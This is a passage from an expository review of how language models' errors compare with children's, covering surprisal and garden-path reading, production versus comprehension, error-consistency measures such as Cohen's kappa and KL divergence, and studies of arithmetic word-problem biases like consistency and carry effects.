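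A steeper relationship between surprisal and effort would not solve the problem either, because any formula based on surprisal alone must predict the same reading time for words with the same surprisal. Timkey and colleagues compared such words, with surprisal between 12 and 15 bits, in ordinary and garden-path sentences. The rereading measure averaged 802 ms in the ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in the garden-path ones.

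This conclusion applies to the probabilities these models produce. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that a neural network's surprisal can account for garden-path effects, so surprisal theory may still be right if people's expectations differ enough from those of standard models. Timkey and colleagues think this is unlikely because the same models predicted forward reading well. They suggest that surprisal captures routine comprehension, while rereading reflects a separate process of noticing and repairing errors. Their explanation seems better, although their data were too noisy to show whether surprisal predicts which individual sentences are harder.

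In research on children, surprisal is therefore a reasonable stand-in for how unexpected a word is, but a poor one for how hard it is to revise an interpretation. If a model underpredicts children's trouble with a garden-path sentence, its expectations may still be like theirs, and the fault may lie in the linking hypothesis that surprisal predicts difficulty. Surprisal also doesn't show which meaning a model favors. This matters because a child who fails to revise may show little extra effort and simply act out the wrong meaning. To identify the model's preferred meaning, the researcher needs another measure, such as the probabilities of two continuations that fit different readings.

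### Saying a word and choosing one

A child makes an error by saying "goed", but a model only gives the word a probability, so its error rate depends on how the researcher gets an answer from it. Suppose that after "Yesterday we" a model gives "went" a probability of 60 percent, "goed" 3 percent and other words the rest. If the researcher compares the two forms as a minimal pair, "went" always has the higher probability, so the error rate is zero. If the researcher samples from the model and counts only these two forms, "goed" makes up about 3/63 of them, or 4.8 percent, which is close to Brian's overall rate for the same verb.

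Published comparisons mix choice tasks with production data. *Language acquisition* (2023) lists as a limitation that its models chose between two continuations, while the children's scores came from structures they used in spontaneous speech.

The kind of response a task requires can also change children's errors. *When regularization gets it wrong* (2018) reports experiments in which adults and six-year-olds learned two invented classifiers, small words that went with nouns according to the nouns' meaning, though not perfectly. The adults learned the pattern and used it in speech. The children ignored it and made their speech more regular than what they had heard, but they over-simplified only in production. A model could match these children on a comprehension test, but that would not show whether it makes the same errors in production.

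*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives a formal reason to treat speaking separately. In its account, a speaker with a message *m* chooses the utterance *u* that minimizes the sum of two surprisals:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \left[ s(m \mid u) + s(u) \right]$$

The first term is high if the listener is unlikely to recover the message, and the second is high if the utterance is unusual or inappropriate for that listener. A language model's probability for a sentence resembles only the second term, and does not include the speaker's judgment about whether the listener will understand.

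Children usually understand words before they say them. In a study of more than 100,000 children by Bornstein and Hendricks, cited in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), comprehension typically came first and stayed ahead. Common explanations are that speech is physically difficult or that infants do not yet intend to communicate. In *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the gap comes from the tasks themselves, since a speaker must select a word from a whole vocabulary while a listener usually has only a few plausible responses to choose from.

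A model's score can depend on whether it has to produce a word or choose between two, even though its knowledge is the same in both tasks. Suppose "cup" is the right word, and the model gives it a probability of 5 percent and "dog" 0.5 percent. If the model has to produce a word, it will produce a different one 95 percent of the time. If it only has to choose between "cup" and "dog", it will be right 91 percent of the time, because 5/5.5 is 0.91.

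Hu and colleagues tested the idea on text-only models and on models that also process images. Both types did worse at production than at comprehension, even though they don't have to control a mouth and presumably have no wish to communicate. The gap was smaller in models with more training, as it is in older children. As in children, it was also larger for predicates, the words that describe actions and properties, than for nouns. The structure of the tasks may therefore be enough to produce the asymmetry, though the result does not rule out a contribution from motor skill or intention in infants. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so the gap in models could be much larger or smaller than in children even though all three patterns match.

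The explanation does not obviously cover one case in Turkish, whose speakers choose a verb ending that indicates whether they witnessed an event or learned of it indirectly. Ünal and Papafragou (2016), in *Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology*, found that children aged three to six produce these endings before they understand them in other people's speech. Production may be unusually easy here because there are only a couple of endings to choose from, but that alone would only shrink the gap between comprehension and production, not reverse it. Something else must make comprehension harder. This may be because a child knows how she found something out but has to infer how another speaker did.

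## How do you measure whether two sets of errors match?

Researchers use at least six standards for deciding whether a model's errors match children's. The table lists them from loosest to strictest, with subtraction as the example.

| What has to match | Example of a match | What the match can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Both score 70 percent | They may fail on different problems |
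| The effect of a manipulation | Both lose ten points when problems require borrowing | The lost points may come from different problems |
| Which items are hard | The problems that fewest children solve are also those the model is least likely to solve | The model may be far better or worse overall |
| Which items a learner fails | A child and a model both fail problems 4, 9 and 17 | They may write different wrong answers |
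| The wrong answer | Both write 35 for 52 − 27 | Two different bugs can produce 35 |
| The distribution of answers | 30 percent of children write 35, and the model gives it a probability of 30 percent | The mixture may not resemble any one child |

The order of these standards is approximate, because some compare groups and others compare individuals. A model that matched the children's whole distribution of answers on every problem would also match their accuracy and the relative difficulty of the problems, but it might not fail the same problems as any particular child.

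A stricter standard for matching errors isn't always more informative. Opedal and colleagues used a looser one when they changed the wording of word problems and looked for a drop in accuracy. Because only the wording changed, any drop can be attributed to the wording. If a child and a model fail the same ten problems, the match is stricter, but the cause could be anything those problems have in common.

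### Failing the same problems

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. Two learners answer the same questions, and the researcher marks each answer only as right or wrong. The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of questions that both got right or both got wrong. Two learners with good scores will often agree by luck, so the researcher also calculates the agreement to expect if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, this is

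$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists already used to compare two people's ratings:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A kappa of 1 means the two learners fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts. Kappa is negative if they tend to fail on different questions.

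Suppose a child gets 80 of 100 problems right and a model gets 70 right. By chance, they should agree on 62 problems (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62). If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. Both are then right on 60 problems and both are wrong on 10. Chance alone predicts 6 shared failures, so even with 70 percent agreement, the child and the model share only 4 more failures than expected.

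*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that kappa can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart. In the example, even if the model failed every problem that the child failed, they would agree on only 90 problems and kappa would be 0.74. The limit is much lower for strong models. The fifth-graders mentioned earlier scored 68.7 percent, and the role-playing models scored at least 95.6 percent. For a student and a model with those two scores, kappa could not exceed 0.18, even if the student also missed every question the model missed. If either learner makes no errors, kappa is zero whatever the other one does.

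Kappa is also a noisy measure. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 percent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. They recommend at least 1,000 questions per learner and an accuracy of about 75 percent, but very few children would complete 1,000 subtraction problems. For the 100-problem example above, the standard formula gives an interval from about 0 to 0.4, so the kappa of 0.21 could reflect almost no shared difficulty or quite a lot. Researchers can pool many children's answers to get a steadier average, but they then learn little about any one child.

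Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy. They are not sufficient because different methods can give the same answers, as the two subtraction bugs do for 52 − 27. But "necessary" seems too strong for children. Most of VanLehn's pupils with bugs changed them overnight, so even the same pupil could show low error consistency between two tests. It therefore makes sense to compare the model–child kappa with the kappa between two children, or between two tests of the same child.

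Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of adults and image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and a standard network. Kappa was 0.711 between two networks of quite different design. Calculating kappa between models would be useful in studies of children too. If a language model shares many more errors with other language models than with any child, its errors probably have more to do with how companies build such models than with how people learn.

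### Children, adults and vision networks

The best developmental use of error consistency so far is in vision. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. On each trial, participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a dog or a clock. The researchers had degraded many of the pictures, for example by turning some pixels black or white. Five networks classified the same pictures.

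The networks trained on the most images recognized degraded pictures about as accurately as people did, and sometimes more accurately, but they made different errors. On degraded pictures, the average kappa was 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between networks and people. On clean pictures, the networks agreed with people no more than expected by chance.

Some of these numbers rest on little data. Only three adults took part in each experiment, and the researchers calculated kappa for any two participants who had seen at least 20 of the same pictures. The older networks were also much less accurate than people, which limits kappa. But Klein and colleagues reanalyzed a larger study of the same kind, with adults and 52 networks, and found that the gap between humans and machines was reliable, though many of the differences between individual networks were not. The gap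 has persisted in newer networks. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

For testing whether a model is childlike, the agreement between age groups matters as much as the accuracy gap. The youngest children were less accurate than adults mainly because they did badly on certain categories. For example, they recognized 36 percent of clean clock pictures, while adults recognized 97 percent. Otherwise, the two groups found much the same pictures difficult. A network that matched adults on this task would probably come close to matching four-year-olds too, so a match could show that the network is humanlike but would be weak evidence that it is childlike. Stronger evidence would require items on which children and adults make different errors.

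### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer a learner gives. For multiple-choice tests, researchers can check whether a model prefers the wrong options that students tend to choose. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, did this with 3,202 questions in subjects from mathematics to reading comprehension. Each question had four options, and at least 50 students had answered it. Students were right 60.5 percent of the time on average. The study tested LLaMA and Qwen models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters.

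The team scored the options in two ways. In the first, the prompt contained the question and all four options, and the team recorded the model's probability for each letter, A to D. In the second, the prompt contained only the question, and the team calculated the average log probability of each option's text. The table shows the range across models and the result expected from picking wrong answers at random.

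| Measure | By letter | By text | Random picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with students' choices among the wrong options | 0.28–0.37 | 0.13–0.18 | 0 |
| Model's wrong answer is the students' favorite wrong answer | 49–59% | 39–44% | 33% |
| Alignment score | 0.73–0.80 | 0.65–0.69 | about 0.6 |

The letter method gave a clearly better match. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because students also compare the options side by side. That seems plausible, and it means the 59 percent figure describes a model taking a multiple-choice test. It does not show that the model would produce the students' most common error without being shown the options.

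The alignment score in the last row is easy to misread. It applies only when the model is wrong, and it divides the share of students who chose the model's answer by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' own example, 30 percent of students choose B, 20 percent choose C and 15 percent choose D, all of them wrong. A model that answers C scores 20/30, or 0.67. But a model that picks among the three at random will average

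$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{30}{30} + \frac{20}{30} + \frac{15}{30}\right) \approx 0.72$$

With questions like that one, an average of 0.76 would be barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues give no chance baseline for their real questions, but their results allow a rough estimate. When scored by text, the smallest Qwen model spread its errors almost evenly over the three distractors (39, 32 and 29 percent) and had an alignment score of 0.648. An exactly even spread would score lower, but no lower than about 0.59. The letter scores are therefore well above chance, and the text scores are only a little above it.

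The headline result is also more modest after chance correction. A model that picks the students' most common wrong answer 59 percent of the time is about 39 percent of the way from random picking to a perfect match. A model that does so 49 percent of the time is about 24 percent of the way. These models' errors therefore have something in common with students' errors but mostly differ from them.

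Liu and colleagues also conclude that small models' errors resemble students' errors as closely as large models' do, which would make small models a cheap source of distractors for new tests. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team scored each model only on the questions it got wrong, which numbered 1,781 for the smallest Qwen model and 435 for the largest. The few questions that a strong model gets wrong may have one unusually tempting distractor or be odd in some other way. A fairer test would use only questions that both models get wrong.

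### Matching the whole distribution

If half of a class's errors are the answer 35 and the other half are scattered, a model can match the most common error and still misrepresent the class. Comparing the full distribution of answers avoids this problem. *DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using models that score how well a picture fits a phrase. Such models can take tests designed for children who respond by pointing or looking. Two of the seven tasks test vocabulary and two test grammar. The other three compare how people and models relate words or pictures to one another. The participants range from four-month-old infants to adults, though no task covers all ages.

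Their measure for the vocabulary and grammar tasks starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $h_i$ is the share of people who choose picture *i* and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(h \parallel q) = \sum_i h_i \log \frac{h_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows quickly if the model gives almost no probability to a picture that many people choose. Suppose 70 percent of children choose the right picture, and 15, 10 and 5 percent choose the three distractors. A model that gives the right picture 70 percent and the same three distractors 5, 10 and 15 percent matches the children's accuracy but has a divergence of 0.11. Uniform guessing would have a divergence of 0.47.

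The models produce raw matching scores, not probabilities, so the researchers have to convert them. Tan and colleagues use a standard conversion (the softmax) with an adjustable exponent $\beta$, which sets how strongly the model favors its best match. They choose the value that fits the human data best:

$$D^{*}_{KL} = \min_{\beta} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\left( h_t \;\Big\|\; \frac{e^{\beta m_{it}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta m_{jt}}} \right)$$

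Here $m_{it}$ is the model's score for picture *i* on trial *t*, and *T* is the number of trials. The same $\beta$ applies to every trial in a comparison. It keeps a model from doing badly merely because the model is more confident than children, but it can't change how the model ranks the pictures.

For a human baseline, the team repeatedly split the participants into two random groups and calculated the divergence between them. They also tested an untrained network with random parameters. Lower numbers in the table mean a closer match to people, but the numbers are comparable only within a row.

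| Task | Participants | Between two groups of people | Best model | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the picture that fits a word | 18 to 30 months | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Choosing the picture that fits a word | 3 to 12 years, and adults | 0.091 | 0.179 | 0.740 |
| Choosing the picture that fits a sentence | 11 to 12 years | 0.028 | 0.576 | 0.908 |

On the vocabulary test for older children, the best model closed about 86 percent of the gap between the untrained network and the human baseline. On grammar, the best model closed only 38 percent of the gap. The grammar distractors often show the same things in different roles, such as a dog chasing a horse instead of a horse chasing a dog.

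In the toddlers' looking task, the best model seems to resemble toddlers more than toddlers resemble each other. This happens because the toddler baseline compares two small halves of the group, each with its own sampling noise, while the model adds none. Tan and colleagues did not correct the baseline for the halving. The data on this task are too noisy to tell the better models apart.

The untrained network also helps identify tasks that don't work. On word association, it scored the same as every trained model (0.495). On a task that measures how infants divide their gaze between two pictures, where higher is better, it scored 0.246, compared with 0.138 for the best trained model and 0.251 for the human baseline. The untrained network has never seen a picture, yet it matches infants almost as well as infants match each other, so a good score on this task is not evidence that a model has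 learned to categorize like an infant.

### Why accuracy has to be controlled

In DevBench, more accurate models gave more humanlike answers, and accuracy predicted human-likeness better than model size or the amount of training data did. Weaker models tended to resemble younger children, and stronger ones older children and adults. The same trend appeared across checkpoints of a single model. Tan and colleagues infer that young children's knowledge of words is more like that of weaker models than that of stronger ones.

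Similar accuracy could also explain a better fit. Suppose 50 percent of four-year-olds and 90 percent of adults choose the right picture. If two models guess whenever they don't get the right answer, the one that is right half the time will fit the four-year-olds better and the one that is right 90 percent of the time will fit the adults better, even if neither shares any misconceptions with the people it fits. Because the right answer usually takes up most of the distribution, a measure based on the whole distribution depends heavily on accuracy.

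One remedy is to leave out the right answer, as Liu and colleagues did for their correlations, and compare only how the errors divide among the distractors. In the example above, the children's errors split 50, 33 and 17 percent, and the model's split 17, 33 and 50. Another remedy is to compare models that have the same accuracy. If one of them still matches children better, the difference must come from the errors.

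The same problem arises with grammar. A model that prefers "we play the sports" to "we play sports" may have picked up the habits of people learning English, or it may just be bad at English. Gao, Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *BLiSS 1.0*, dealt with this by adding a third sentence with an invented error. Their benchmark has 136,867 such triplets, which they built from the writing of second-language learners:

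- **Corrected:** There are a lot of benefits when we play sports.
- **Learner's error:** There are a lot of benefits when we play the sports.
- **Invented error:** There are a lot of benefits when the we play sports.

Both errors add an unnecessary "the", but one comes from a learner and the other was invented. The team compared the sentences by their average surprisal per token. A model with good English and some sensitivity to learners' habits should assign the lowest surprisal to the corrected sentence and the highest to the one with the invented error.

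The best models preferred the real error to the invented one about 67 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. They preferred the learner's sentence to the corrected one only about 13 percent of the time, so poor English can't explain the result. They put all three sentences in the expected order in 55 to 58 percent of cases, where chance is 17 percent because there are six possible orders. Models trained on learners' essays did worse. They often preferred the learner's sentence to the correction, but most could barely tell real errors from invented ones.

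The invented errors may be too easy a baseline. "The we" is a very rare sequence in English, while "the sports" is common, so any competent model would assign the invented version a lower probability, even if it had nothing in common with learners. A result involving the learners' first languages is more suggestive. A French–English model gave the real error a higher probability than the invented one in 82 percent of triplets from French speakers, compared with 68 percent overall. To be sure that French was responsible, researchers would need to show that models trained on other languages do less well on the same triplets. Because the writers were learning a second language, Gao and colleagues' results don't show how models compare with children learning their first.

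### How good could a match be?

A chance baseline marks the bottom of the scale. The top is the noise ceiling, which depends on how well the human data agree with themselves. To estimate it, researchers split the participants into two halves, average the answers to each item within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Half a sample is noisier than a whole one, so they then apply the Spearman–Brown correction:

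$$r_{full} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

If the halves of a class correlate at 0.6, the correction gives 0.75, the correlation to expect between this class and another of the same size. Squaring it gives an R² of 0.56, the share of the variation in one class's averages that the other's would predict. A model with an R² of 0.5 would therefore predict the class almost as well as a second class of children would, even though 0.5 might look mediocre. A perfect model could reach an R² of 0.75, because it would have no sampling noise of its own.

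*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) applied this method on a large scale, converting 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning into a common format and giving them to 50 language models. The experiments cover human reasoning in general, not children's in particular. Many involve judgments with no right answer, such as how much blame a person deserves.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average R² of 0.59 on text experiments, 0.58 on those with images and 0.43 on those with video. The human figures were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92, and the random baseline for text was 0.07. The human figures are high enough that noisy data can't explain the gap. The models also didn't differ from people simply because they were more accurate. In the eleven experiments with a published accuracy, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 73 percent, and Gemini matched people better where its accuracy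 was higher relative to theirs.

The gap could still have come from mistakes in converting the experiments. Wu and colleagues therefore reran 15 of the converted experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages predicted the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. This suggests that most of the gap is real. It also shows that a split-half ceiling can be too high, because two halves of one sample share recruitment, instructions and time period. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini predicted the original averages slightly better than the new participants' averages did.

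R² is a squared correlation, so a model that rated everybody 20 points more blameworthy than people do would still score a perfect 1. It also uses only averages, which hide how much people disagree. Wu and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers to the same question vary less than different people's answers. The spread was 72 percent of the human spread for GPT-5.2, 38 percent for Gemini and 10 percent for Claude Opus.

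To compare full distributions, the team therefore asked each model to state what share of people would give each answer. On text experiments, Gemini's median distance from the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.29 with repeated sampling to 0.11 with stated predictions. But this method measures how well a model predicts people's answers, not whether it behaves like them. An experienced teacher might correctly predict that a third of her class will write 35 for 52 − 27, but she would write 25 herself.

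## Do language models share children's difficulties with arithmetic word problems?

Language models share only some of children's difficulties with arithmetic word problems. In the best-controlled comparison so far, by Opedal and colleagues, models did worse on the wordings and situations that children find hard, but most models, unlike children, had no extra trouble with carrying. The study divided solving a word problem into three steps and tested one feature for each. A child first works out what situation the text describes (comprehension), then turns it into a calculation such as 9 − 4 (planning), and finally does the calculation (execution).

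| Step | Easier for children | Harder for children |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Mia has 9 pens. Leo has 4 fewer pens than Mia. How many does Leo have? | Mia has 9 pens. Mia has 4 more pens than Leo. How many does Leo have? |
| Planning | Mia has 9 pens. She gives 4 pens to Leo. How many does Mia have? | Mia has 9 pens. Leo has 4 fewer pens than Mia. How many does Leo have? |
| Execution | Mia has 586 pens. Leo has 243 fewer pens than Mia. How many does Leo have? | Mia has 621 pens. Leo has 278 fewer pens than Mia. How many does Leo have? |

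The first row illustrates consistency bias. Both problems need 9 − 4, but the second contains the word "more", which suggests adding, so psychologists call its wording inconsistent. In 1987, Anne Lewis and Richard Mayer proposed that people prefer the consistent form and have to rearrange an inconsistent statement before they can use it, which adds a step where they can make a mistake. The typical mistake is a reversal error, here 9 + 4 = 13. Adults make it too. Bestgen (2009), in *Computational requirement and the misunderstanding of language inconsistent word problems*, cites Lewis and Mayer's finding that 13 percent of undergraduates made reversal errors on inconsistent problems and under 1 percent on consistent ones.

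The second row contrasts a transfer problem, in which something changes hands, with a comparison of two fixed amounts. A young child can solve the transfer problem by counting out nine pens and taking four away. The comparison problem seems to require matching one set against another, a more advanced strategy.

The last row illustrates the carry effect. Both answers are 343, but only 621 − 278 requires borrowing, which Opedal and colleagues count as a kind of carry. The usual explanation is that carrying puts an extra load on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

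A recent survey shows how large the first two effects can be. Kónya and Vértessy (2026), in *Factors affecting the difficulty of comparison-type word problems in primary mathematics*, gave twelve one-step problems to 651 Hungarian pupils in grades 3 and 4. Every problem used the numbers 33 and 3, and the pupils only had to write in the right operation sign. Three of the problems that called for 33 − 3 correspond to the first two rows of the table:

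| Type of problem | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | All pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change (like a transfer) | 90.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% |
| Comparison, consistent wording | 81.5% | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Comparison, inconsistent wording | 54.1% | 69.7% | 61.1% |

Almost all the pupils (98.6 percent) could work out 33 − 3 when it was written as plain arithmetic, so their errors came from choosing the wrong operation. The numbers also appeared in a different order in the two comparison problems, so wording may not explain the whole 25-point drop between them. But across the survey, number order had a much weaker effect than inconsistent wording.

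### How Opedal and colleagues built and scored the problems

Opedal and colleagues wrote a program to generate new problems, partly so that the models could not have seen them in training. The program works in four stages:

1. It chooses a structure, which is a sequence of statements with blanks for the details. In the consistency test, each structure has one comparison and up to four other statements, such as transfers.
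2. It fills in names, objects and numbers from 2 to 20. If any intermediate result falls below 0 or above 999, it draws new numbers. (For the carry test, all the numbers have three digits, because children seem to remember the answers to small sums.)
3. It turns each statement into a sentence, using templates that the researchers wrote by hand.
4. It sends the text to GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct mistakes such as "watchs".

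In the last stage, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes rewrote an inconsistent statement as a consistent one, which could have invalidated the consistency test. To prevent this, the team discarded any problem in which the number of sentences or a word like "more" had changed. Three of the researchers then checked 100 examples for each test and found no errors.

Each test has 500 pairs of problems, which the researchers matched as closely as they could. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of the feature is the average difference within pairs:

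$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{500} \sum_{i=1}^{500} \left( Y_i^{\text{easier}} - Y_i^{\text{harder}} \right)$$

Statisticians call this a conditional average treatment effect. The "treatment" is the feature that the researchers vary, and "conditional" means that the result applies to this class of problems and may not apply to others. GPT-4 Turbo solved 452 of the consistent problems (90.4 percent) and 362 of the inconsistent ones (72.4 percent), an effect of 18 percentage points. In at least 90 pairs, it solved the consistent version but not the inconsistent one.

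### What the models found hard

The team tested versions of Meta's LLaMA2 and Mistral AI's Mistral and Mixtral, as well as GPT-4 Turbo. They included both base and instruction-tuned models. They tested most models with both direct prompting, in which the model answers immediately, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the researchers add "Let's think step by step" and the model writes out its working first. The table gives the percentage of problems that two of the instruction-tuned models solved.

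| Model and prompt | Consistent / inconsistent | Transfer / comparison | No carry / carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B Chat, direct | 16.4 / 11.8 | 25.4 / 18.2 | 65.6 / 59.6 |
| LLaMA2 13B Chat, chain-of-thought | 67.0 / 28.6 | 79.4 / 48.0 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, direct | 23.4 / 21.8 | 42.6 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 96.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, chain-of-thought | 85.4 / 71.6 | 98.2 / 83.8 | 97.0 / 94.6 |

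Consistency bias was the most reliable result, significant in 20 of 23 combinations of model and prompt. Writing out the steps made the models more accurate but usually widened the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent problems. For LLaMA2 13B Chat, the gap grew from 5 points to 38, though it may have been small at first partly because the model failed most problems of both kinds under direct prompting.

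These scores don't show whether the models made reversal errors. In the pens problem, an answer of 13 would be a reversal error and 6 would be a different kind of error, but both count as wrong.

Comparison problems were harder than transfer problems for nearly every model. The clearest exception was the base version of Mistral 7B, which scored 9 points higher on comparisons when it wrote out its steps. This test was less well controlled than the first because the program chose consistent or inconsistent wording at random for each comparison. A problem could contain up to five comparisons, so only about one in five problems would have had no inconsistent wording. Some of the gap between transfers and comparisons must therefore come from consistency bias.

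If half the comparison problems are consistent and half inconsistent, the Hungarian pupils' average score on them is about 74 percent, 20 points below their score on the change problem. With consistent wording only, the gap is less than 8 points, so more than half of the apparent difficulty of comparisons would be due to wording. A cleaner test would compare transfers with consistent comparisons only.

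### Models have trouble with different carries

The paper counts only one of the 23 carry results as significant, which slightly oversimplifies the results. Under direct prompting, the four smaller LLaMA2 models (7 and 13 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning) all did 5 to 7 points worse on problems with a carry. Each of those gaps would be significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level, but the paper uses a stricter threshold. The four gaps also aren't independent findings, since the models are closely related and solved the same problems.

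The gap between problems with and without a carry disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter versions. When the small models wrote out their steps, it disappeared or even reversed, with LLaMA2 7B scoring 5.6 points higher on problems with a carry. The carry effect was therefore limited to a few weak models under one kind of prompt, unlike the stable bias seen in children.

The other results don't rule out an effect of carrying. Mistral 7B had a gap of only 0.4 points under direct prompting, but a rough calculation from its p-value gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. Mixtral solved about 95 percent of both kinds of problem, which left little room for a large gap.

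Later work suggests a better explanation for the weak result: the presence of a carry is the wrong thing to measure in a language model. A child who adds on paper starts with the units, so she knows whether to carry by the time she reaches the hundreds. A model that answers directly usually writes the hundreds digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the columns to the right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested how this affects the addition of three-digit numbers in Mistral and Google's Gemma. The models generally got the hundreds digit right when looking one column ahead was enough to determine it.

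In 172 + 264, for example, 7 + 6 in the tens column produces a carry whatever the units are, so the hundreds digit is easy to predict. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the tens column carries only because the units column does. Models often fail on problems like this. They also have trouble with 141 + 253, where the tens digits add up to 9 but no column carries. Opedal and colleagues would have counted the first two as carry problems and the third as a no-carry problem. A model could therefore have trouble with carrying and still show almost no difference between the two groups.

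The same weakness persists in stronger models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on additions of increasing length. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63 percent of GPT-5's errors, 88 percent of Claude's and 92 percent of Gemini's. In one, the model in effect shifted one of the numbers sideways, so that the wrong digits lined up. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. Errors of this second kind occurred roughly independently of one another. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability $p$, it gets $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$, so with an error rate of 2 percent it has an 82 percent chance of getting ten right.

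*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern that looks even less like a child's. At three stages of a model's later training, its accuracy was highest (97 to 100 percent) on additions with a carry in every column and lowest (66 to 74 percent) on additions that looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but did not. A child with limited working memory should find the additions with real carry chains harder.

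*The Shape of Addition* (2026) hypothesizes that models make carrying errors because they store a carry as a continuous quantity, rather than a yes or no, and then round it down. If the column to the right adds up to 14, the quantity is 1.4 and the carry is 1. If the column adds up to 9, the quantity is 0.9, and a little noise is enough to change the carry from 0 to 1.

*No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* (2026) notes that human performance depends on how large the sum of the units is, as well as on whether it reaches 10. A more informative experiment would therefore plot errors against that sum, from 0 to 18, for both children and models. If these accounts are right, the models' errors should cluster around 9 and 10, while the children's should jump at 10 and stay high.

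### Why would a model share children's difficulties?

Opedal and colleagues suggest that the first two biases come from the training text. Adults who find inconsistent comparisons awkward may write fewer of them, leaving fewer examples for the model to learn from. The team counted 260 transfers and 18 comparisons in existing word problems of the kind that models train on. Of the comparisons, 15 were consistent and 3 were inconsistent.

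These numbers match the direction of both effects but not their relative size. Transfers outnumber comparisons by 14 to 1, and consistent wording outnumbers inconsistent wording by 5 to 1, yet the gap between transfers and comparisons is not reliably larger than the gap between consistent and inconsistent wording. Three inconsistent problems are also too few to infer much about a training set of trillions of words.

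Another explanation is that models and children solve the problems in a similar way and so have difficulty with the same ones. For example, a model might also have to change "Mia has 4 more pens than Leo" to "Leo has 4 fewer pens than Mia" before using it. Both explanations could be true, since a model might come to rely on the consistent form because it has seen too few inconsistent problems. Children may well meet the same shortage in their textbooks, in which case lack of practice would explain some of their difficulty too.

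The most direct way to separate the explanations would be to train copies of one model on different mixtures of problems. If frequency alone causes consistency bias, a model trained mostly on inconsistent comparisons should do worse on consistent ones. If the bias arises because the model has to reverse the comparison in inconsistent statements, it should still do worse on those when both forms are equally common.

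Another test could build on Bestgen's experiments with undergraduates, who made more reversal errors when the calculation was harder. In one experiment, 4 of 101 misread an inconsistent statement when the problem had one step, and 17 did when the final question required three more operations. Bestgen interprets this as a sign that calculating and understanding compete for the same limited attention. If a model's reversal errors also increased when only the numbers became harder, this would be better evidence of a shared process than the accuracy gap alone. It would also suggest that the three steps are less separate than Opedal and colleagues' scheme implies.

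Opedal and colleagues point out that the most useful biases would be ones that children have and adults don't. Adults also have consistency bias, and Opedal and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether adults find comparisons harder than transfers. They speculate that models lack the carry effect because it is weaker in adults. *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015) reports that both children and adults are slower and make more errors on sums with a carry, so adults do have the effect. This doesn't refute the speculation, because adults who find carrying harder need not avoid it when they write problems.

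### What the comparison lacks

Opedal and colleagues did not test children. They avoided published test items, which the models might already have seen, so they had no children's scores on the same problems. They can therefore say whether an effect has the same direction in children and models, but not whether it is equally large. GPT-4 Turbo's 18-point consistency gap and the Hungarian pupils' 25-point gap look similar but come from different tasks. The pupils only had to choose an operation for a one-step problem, while GPT-4 Turbo had to calculate the answer to problems of up to five steps.

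The team could obtain the items from only one earlier study, which tested undergraduates on eight pairs of problems. GPT-4 Turbo solved six of the consistent problems and five of the inconsistent ones.

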